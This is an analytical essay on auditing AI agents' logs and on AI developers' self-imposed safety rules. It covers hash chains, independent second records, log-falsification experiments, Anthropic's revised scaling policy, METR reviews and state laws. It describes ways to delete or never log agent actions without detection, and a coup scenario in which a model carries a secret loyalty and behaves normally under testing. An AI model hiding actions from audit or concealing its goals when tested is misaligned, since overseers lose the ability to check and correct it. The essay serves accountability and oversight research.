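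If an outsider stores the number of records and the latest hash after every 100 calls, Ben has to remove call 412 before the outsider's next visit, at call 500.

The directors can avoid that deadline by changing the harness so that it never logs the call. Every hash the outsider stores will then match, but the mail company's records will still list 1,000 emails.

| Record | Ben removes call 412 from the log | The harness never logs call 412 |
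|---|---|---|
| Plain log | Not detected | Not detected |
| Hash chain that the firm holds | Not detected if Ben recomputes it | Not detected |
| Hash chain whose latest value an outsider stores | Detected, unless Ben acts before the outsider's next visit | Not detected |
| Second record that the mail company keeps | Detected | Detected |

To find the missing call, an auditor compares the two records in both directions. If $A$ is the set of calls in the agent's log and $M$ the set in the mail company's records, then

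$$M \setminus A = \{\text{call } 412\}, \qquad A \setminus M = \varnothing$$

The first result lists what is missing from the agent's log. The second lists any calls the firm invented, and here it is empty.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no check of the log alone can establish that the log is complete. In one case, an agent makes 999 calls and the harness logs them all. In another, the agent makes the same 999 calls plus one more, which the harness leaves out. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so any test that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases. If that answer is "complete", it is wrong in the second case.

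The mail company's records are limited too, because they cover only requests that reached it. If the agent also read the contract on the firm's own disk, no outsider has a record of that. The mail company may also be unable to tell the agent's emails from those of the firm's staff. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give agents separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. With a shared key, the mail company can prove that the email came from the firm but not that the agent sent it.

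### Logs that already lose calls

Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework itself. They then ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Its logs were missing calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, either for this reason or for one other. The harness had not executed the rejected calls, but an investigator reading the log would not know the model had attempted them.

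The researchers also made another harness, aider, falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. They gave the harness a hash chain over its own log, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal tampering. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, then asked AI models and people whether the altered and original logs had been changed. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals.

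Comparing the log with a second record worked far better. A separate program logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An AI attacker that knew the rules got 35 false entries past the check by repeating genuine sentences. After a one-line fix, all 50 of its further attempts failed. These results come from tasks of at most seven minutes.

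However, the operator also ran the separate program, so it could have rewritten both records. Dai and colleagues therefore checked 708 calls to the model against the model provider's own copies, and all of them matched. An operator cannot alter those copies, but they exist only if another company runs the model.

The provider's copies also show only the messages between the harness and the model. In another experiment, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed, so the record of their messages contained the false result. The record of processes revealed the false report in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

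### What stronger logs cost

*Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its hashes so that the operator cannot rewrite old records without being detected. It groups calls into batches (of 100, for example), arranges each batch in a Merkle tree and posts to a public blockchain a hash that depends on the tree's root. Two companies in a dispute can then check a record without having agreed beforehand on a witness they both trust.

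The recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per call. For the storage firm's 1,000 calls, that comes to about a twentieth of a second and half a megabyte. At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing the ten hashes would cost about 2 cents on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $69 on Ethereum itself.

They tested four kinds of tampering at ten places in an artificial log of 10,000 events.

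| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Published hashes as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last record. It detected the other edits and deletions only because the simulated attacker, unlike Ben, did not recompute the chain. Recomputing it creates a second valid version of the log, which only the published hashes revealed. An operator can still rewrite a batch before it closes, or delay publication to gain more time.

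The researchers do not claim their log is complete, because a call that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace. They suggest, but have not built, a gateway for all tool calls that would run on attested hardware, so that outsiders could check that the operator had not changed the gateway's program.

A crash or power cut can also leave an action unrecorded if it happens after the agent acts but before the system writes the log. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much storing the record first slows a system down. The prototype checks each request against a policy and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached permanent storage. It handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk, and about 242 when it waited for the disk on every request.

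With one worker handling one request at a time, each request waited about 4 milliseconds, so the storage firm's agent would need about four extra seconds for its 1,000 calls. That hardly matters for one agent, but it could slow a service that handles thousands of requests a second.

The receipts can also help bind an operator. If the customer holds a receipt for call 412, the firm cannot convincingly deny that the record existed. But the prototype does not stop the firm from keeping two versions of the log, restoring an old copy or sending a request that bypasses the system.

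In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), an agent reaches its tools through a gateway that stores evidence of each action before allowing it. If the gateway cannot reach the evidence store, it refuses the action. An agent with no other route to its tools therefore cannot use them without leaving a record. In one test, the gateway blocked an agent that tried to act while the store was down.

This binds the agent much more tightly than the operator. Muruaga assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the evidence store, but the storage firm would run both, and Ben could alter them.

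Most of the evaluation tested the gateway's permission rules, not its log. One rule forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the company. With a full list of forbidden pairs, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in a public set of tests. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of the attempts succeeded. In a separate set of tests, the rules also lowered agents' success rate on legitimate work by 8.6 percentage points, even when a simulated person approved risky steps.

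All the tests used artificial tasks, and Muruaga designed the attacks that targeted the gateway's safeguards, including its log. The gateway made 99 per cent of its decisions within 0.24 milliseconds, but that figure excludes writing to storage, which took up most of the time in Beshane's measurements.

### When an operator may call its log complete

Operators often make broad claims about their agents, such as that every action is logged. Zhao wants operators to specify four things for each claim before anyone examines the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The paper applies this to six common claims.

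| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Records from the run identify the same model, tools and controls as those in force | That the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged." | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every relevant action must reach | That no action avoided every recorded route |
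| "A person approves every external transmission." | A separate server holds an approval, valid at the time, for each action and its details | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy in force, checked against the records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Another party holds a hash to check the log against, and the log matches a record the agent does not write | That the log is tamper-proof, and anything the second record does not cover |
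| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | Named versions, a repeatable test and a comparison with a trivial method for each source of data | That the result applies to a new deployment |

(Over-privilege means giving an agent more access than its task requires. The comparison matters because a trivial method can score well. On Zhao's own benchmark, one set of detection rules scored 0.654 out of 1, but flagging every agent as over-privileged scored 0.601.)

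To claim that its log is complete, an operator needs a second record that no relevant action can bypass, and it must explain any entry that appears in only one of the two. Even then, it can claim completeness only for the actions the second record covers.

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm that claims a person approved every external email with an attachment in March. For one email, a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the log of the server that issues approvals shows none. If that log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim. The firm's mail gateway also shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. Zhao calls the unlisted email "undecidable" because a person may have sent it from the same account. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email the gateway delivered in March with an approval.

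In this example, the firm's own IT department runs the gateway, and Zhao counts it as independent because the agent's team doesn't control it. That is enough to catch a team hiding its agent's mistakes, but it doesn't bind the firm, because the directors could order both departments to change their records. Binding the firm even when all the insiders agree to cheat requires a second record outside the firm, such as the mail company's. Ben could still change the firm's log by himself, but anyone who compared it with the mail company's records would notice.

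### Drafts and guidance

Agent logs still had no agreed standard in autumn 2026. Several people had submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but anyone can submit one, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a common log format with a hash chain and optional signatures. A shared format would make logs easier to compare, but an operator that holds both the chain and the signing key could still rebuild the log, as Ben did.

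*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) has the platform that governs an agent sign every log entry, so that the agent can't write its own record. But the same platform runs the log and is the only party that can add entries. Hood leaves the detailed rules for outside witnesses to a later version. The draft requires entries for events such as creating, suspending and retiring an agent, but not for its tool calls, so the storage firm could follow it without logging any of the 1,000 emails.

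*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the draft closest to the mail company's second record. It proposes that the user, the agent and the service the agent calls each record their own part, with shared identifiers linking the records. In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The traveller's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. Linked records could show which of the three agents was at fault. The draft also lets each agent's operator store the records itself, though Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operator.

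A working group at the same organisation has adopted a broader draft on agent identity, which requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao points out that the minimum fields for these records include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that meets the minimum could therefore record that call 412 sent an email but not that the email went to a stranger.

Guidance that followed an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, developers should record inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep the agents' records consistent. These duties fall mainly on the organisations that build and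 run the agents, and the guidance on auditability does not call for an outside party to keep a second record.

Experts also disagree about what to record. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out a model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it. The recorder stores the action the model proposed and what happened next.

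### A perfect record of a permitted but harmful act

Critics can object that even a perfect log does not prevent harmful actions. If the agent had permission to send emails, call 412 broke no rule that the software could check, and the stranger would still have the contract even though the log described the call accurately. Muruaga's results support this objection, because they include successful attacks that a complete log would have recorded without preventing. In the tests where the gateway stopped all data theft, 60.4 per cent of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded, because the agent had permission for that type of action.

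Such a record is still useful afterwards, because the customer can use it to prove what happened and demand compensation, and the firm can check whether the agent sent other contracts to the wrong people. A firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to restrict the agent beforehand. But somebody has to examine the record, and reading the Hugging Face agent's 17,600 actions at one a minute would take twelve days without a break. A program can quickly find a call missing from one of two logs, but it cannot easily determine whether a permitted email was harmful.

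Preventing harm requires a check before the action. Muruaga's gateway can require a single-use approval for a high-impact action. The approval is tied to the action's exact details, so approval to send the contract to the customer could not be used to send it to a stranger. The weak point is the person who approves the action, as it was at Bybit. Zhao warns that people asked to approve every action may come to trust the agent too readily, and suggests letting them approve a limited batch with named recipients and attachments. The storage firm could also hold outgoing contracts for ten minutes so that staff or customers could cancel a mistake. A delay would be practical for contracts, but not for every step of an agent that makes thousands of calls.

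The firm could switch off these checks too, but an auditor could still compare the mail company's records with the approvals and find any contract that the agent had sent without approval.

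## The rules AI developers enforce on themselves

The storage firm runs its agent, but the company that developed the agent's model controls much more. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The company also writes the model's standing instructions, sets its own safety rules, tests its models against them and decides what to publish about the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps old versions of its safety policy online, so outsiders can trace how its rules have changed.

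### Two people to reach the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, for its newest model. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization, which requires an engineer to get a second person's approval before accessing the model's weights.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the files come to 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second. A thief would then need

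$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000 \text{ MB}}{10 \text{ MB/s}} = 200{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 56 \text{ hours}$$

With these invented figures, the limit would delay a theft enough to give Anthropic's security staff two days to notice it. The limit does nothing for outsiders, and the company's leaders could order the staff to lift it.

Anthropic also narrowed its promise about insiders. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the new protections, it removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The term covered anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could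 steal the weights. Anthropic may be right about the size of the risk, but it no longer promised that its security would stop those few employees, who are the people a two-person rule is meant to guard against.

Someone who can't copy a model can still change its behaviour by editing its instructions. In May 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, announced that someone had altered Grok's instructions without permission and bypassed the usual review. After the change, Grok raised a political topic in unrelated conversations. xAI promised that staff would no longer be able to make such changes without review, and began publishing the instructions.

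Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of its safety rules, does not require two people to approve a change to Claude's instructions or to the systems that monitor it. The company does have review procedures for software changes, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) counts code review among the measures that can block harmful actions inside the company. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Because Anthropic would keep these logs itself, they would have the weakness described for agents' records.

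Anthropic recognises that its own leaders could be a threat. For models that can automate AI research, its policy recommends controls on everyone's use of them, "up to and including the company's CEO." But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### A workforce that does not refuse orders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why controls should cover the people at the top. Seizing a country has so far required many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace those helpers. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use such systems.

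The argument describes three dangers. Leaders could openly build an AI workforce that obeys only them. A few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves while everyone else used weaker ones. Or an insider could give a model a secret loyalty, which might work as follows:

1. The insider alters the training so that the model serves one person's interests but behaves normally when anyone tests it.
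2. The company, its customers and perhaps the army come to rely on the model.
3. The model helps to develop its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
4. The insider uses the systems that now carry it.

The third step resembles Thompson's infected compiler, which put its hidden rules into every later version.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models to assist a coup, including in work for governments, and to let independent groups test whether the models comply. Auditors would search the models, their training data and the training code for secret loyalties. Security measures would have to work even against senior executives, and several independent groups would have access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to require all this by law and to buy AI from more than one supplier.

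Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on AI having capabilities well beyond writing code. A company's leaders would also still depend on people they do not employ, including the owners of data centres. One of the remedies, giving more groups access to powerful systems, creates more chances for misuse or theft. But two-party approval, independent testing and audits of training data also help against ordinary sabotage, so their usefulness does not depend on the most extreme scenario. The paper recommends putting the remedies in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, because executives who already commanded a loyal AI workforce would have little reason to accept limits on it.

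### Nine versions of a safety policy

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing the development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and records the changes and its reasons for them in a changelog.

| Version | Dropped or loosened | Added or tightened |
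|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests specified in advance; full assessments at least every three months, now every six | Internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the tests for the next danger level before reaching it | New thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders | |
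| 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Statement that it may pause in cases the policy does not list |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | A trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons (direction unclear) | |
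| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regularly cleared staff | Duty to disclose that it has redacted a public report |

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but has not committed to one.

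Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors but cannot veto the changes. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The Norwegian constitution, by contrast, cannot change until voters have elected a new parliament.

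No single executive can rewrite the policy, and Anthropic cannot easily hide a change because it posts each new version with the differences marked. But the officer decides how to interpret the rules in particular cases. The officer and the chief executive also decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough, and they tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also notes this exception.

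The 200 employees who read the full risk reports are a further check. They can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If each had a 1 per cent chance of speaking out about a serious deception, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

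This is Schelling's remedy of making a bet with so many people that nobody can buy them all off. But the employees' decisions would not be independent, because they share an employer and perhaps a financial interest in its success, and each may expect somebody else to speak up.

### A threshold that moved in July

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if progress became twice as fast and automation was a plausible cause. In the policy's example, progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, with a factor of 3 from extra computing power and another 3 from better methods. Twice the pace means two years' progress in one:

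$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

On 8 July 2026 Anthropic settled a doubtful case by rewording the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI assistance, but AI kept it at a factor of 9. Since 3² is 9, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but there would be no visible acceleration. This case does not cross the reworded threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

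That reasoning is defensible, but the change also affects when Anthropic must obtain a full outside review. A model beyond the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain the review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on one. Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has passed it. The Trust's power to demand a review, added in April, matters because it does not depend on either decision.

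### The case for keeping the power to revise

Developers argue that they know too little to write permanent rules, and Anthropic's changelog supports this. Anthropic's three-month testing schedule pushed teams to repeat their tests instead of improving them. Its 2023 policy also required stronger security once models reached a certain level of ability to operate and copy themselves without help, but Anthropic later concluded that this level did not justify the added security. A company that could not correct such rules would spend effort on the wrong precautions.

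Anthropic explains the change in version 3.0 differently, saying that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Critics reply that new knowledge can justify a better test but doesn't explain why failing the test should no longer have a fixed consequence. They also distrust the timing, because a company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to loosen a rule just as it starts to cost the company money. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a pause leaves the field to careless rivals, "has not yet arisen". A promise that lapses when a reckless competitor appears also gives the public no protection during a race, when the public needs it most.

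The critics have the better argument on procedure. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks, so voters, customers and employees had little time to object to any of them. Anthropic could bind itself more tightly and still keep the power to revise. For instance, stricter rules could take effect immediately, while looser ones would require the Trust's consent and a 60-day wait. This would delay any urgent correction that happened to loosen a rule.

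The freedom to revise its rules can also make a company more cautious. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company gives up sales during the pause, and none of its published rules obviously required it, but the people who imposed the pause can also end it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's recent measures voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version of the policy as current.

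Anthropic also reports keeping a promise. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards as effectively as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. The comparison is public, which is useful, but Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result.

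### What METR could read

Outside reviewers can test such judgements if they see more than the public does. Even the public version of Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

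METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, received the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its internal monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

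The public could read Anthropic's rating but could not have discovered the reason for it. The reason for a low rating matters because the next model may be more capable. Safeguards that keep the risk low may still work on that model, but a limit on capability no longer keeps the risk low once the developer overcomes it.

The October review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report Anthropic had written, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR kept its conclusions. But readers who see only published reviews cannot know how many a company would have vetoed.

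METR then obtained better terms for two assessments published on 5 November. It saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

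Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger if speed is part of the problem, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. The public now knows that evidence exists and that METR has seen and judged it, but cannot read it to check METR's judgment.

Reviewers also have no power to stop a release. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, whatever the reviewers write. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's public disagreement is good evidence of its independence, but METR depends on Anthropic for access to the next report.

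### State laws and a White House accord

Laws can bind a developer even if everyone inside it agrees to break its own rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the duties in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers Illinois. The federal commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives their deadlines.

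| Rule | Main duties of large developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
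| White House accord | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |

California's SB 53 makes some of a company's promises legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. The developer may still rewrite the framework. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, so the public may learn of a looser rule a month after it takes effect. The law also doesn't automatically cover every promise a developer makes. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not by itself break the law.

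The penalties are small. New York fines developers at most $1 million for a first violation, and its law applies to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who take in $1 million in under 18 hours. Developers would probably worry more about publicity, lawsuits and the loss of government contracts, but all of these require someone to discover the violation. Illinois's audits are therefore the most important addition, but they are more than a year away.

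The accord that President Trump published on 29 September 2026 should produce auditors sooner. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is only "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*), though legislation may follow.

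The order of the deadlines weakens the audits further. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. For the first month, an auditor may have little besides a company's own rules to judge it by. Each company also hires its own auditor, as PTI does for the root key.

Developers can also try to change the law. Amodei has proposed federal legislation that would require audits, give evaluators inside each company employee-like access, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in the autumn, would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.
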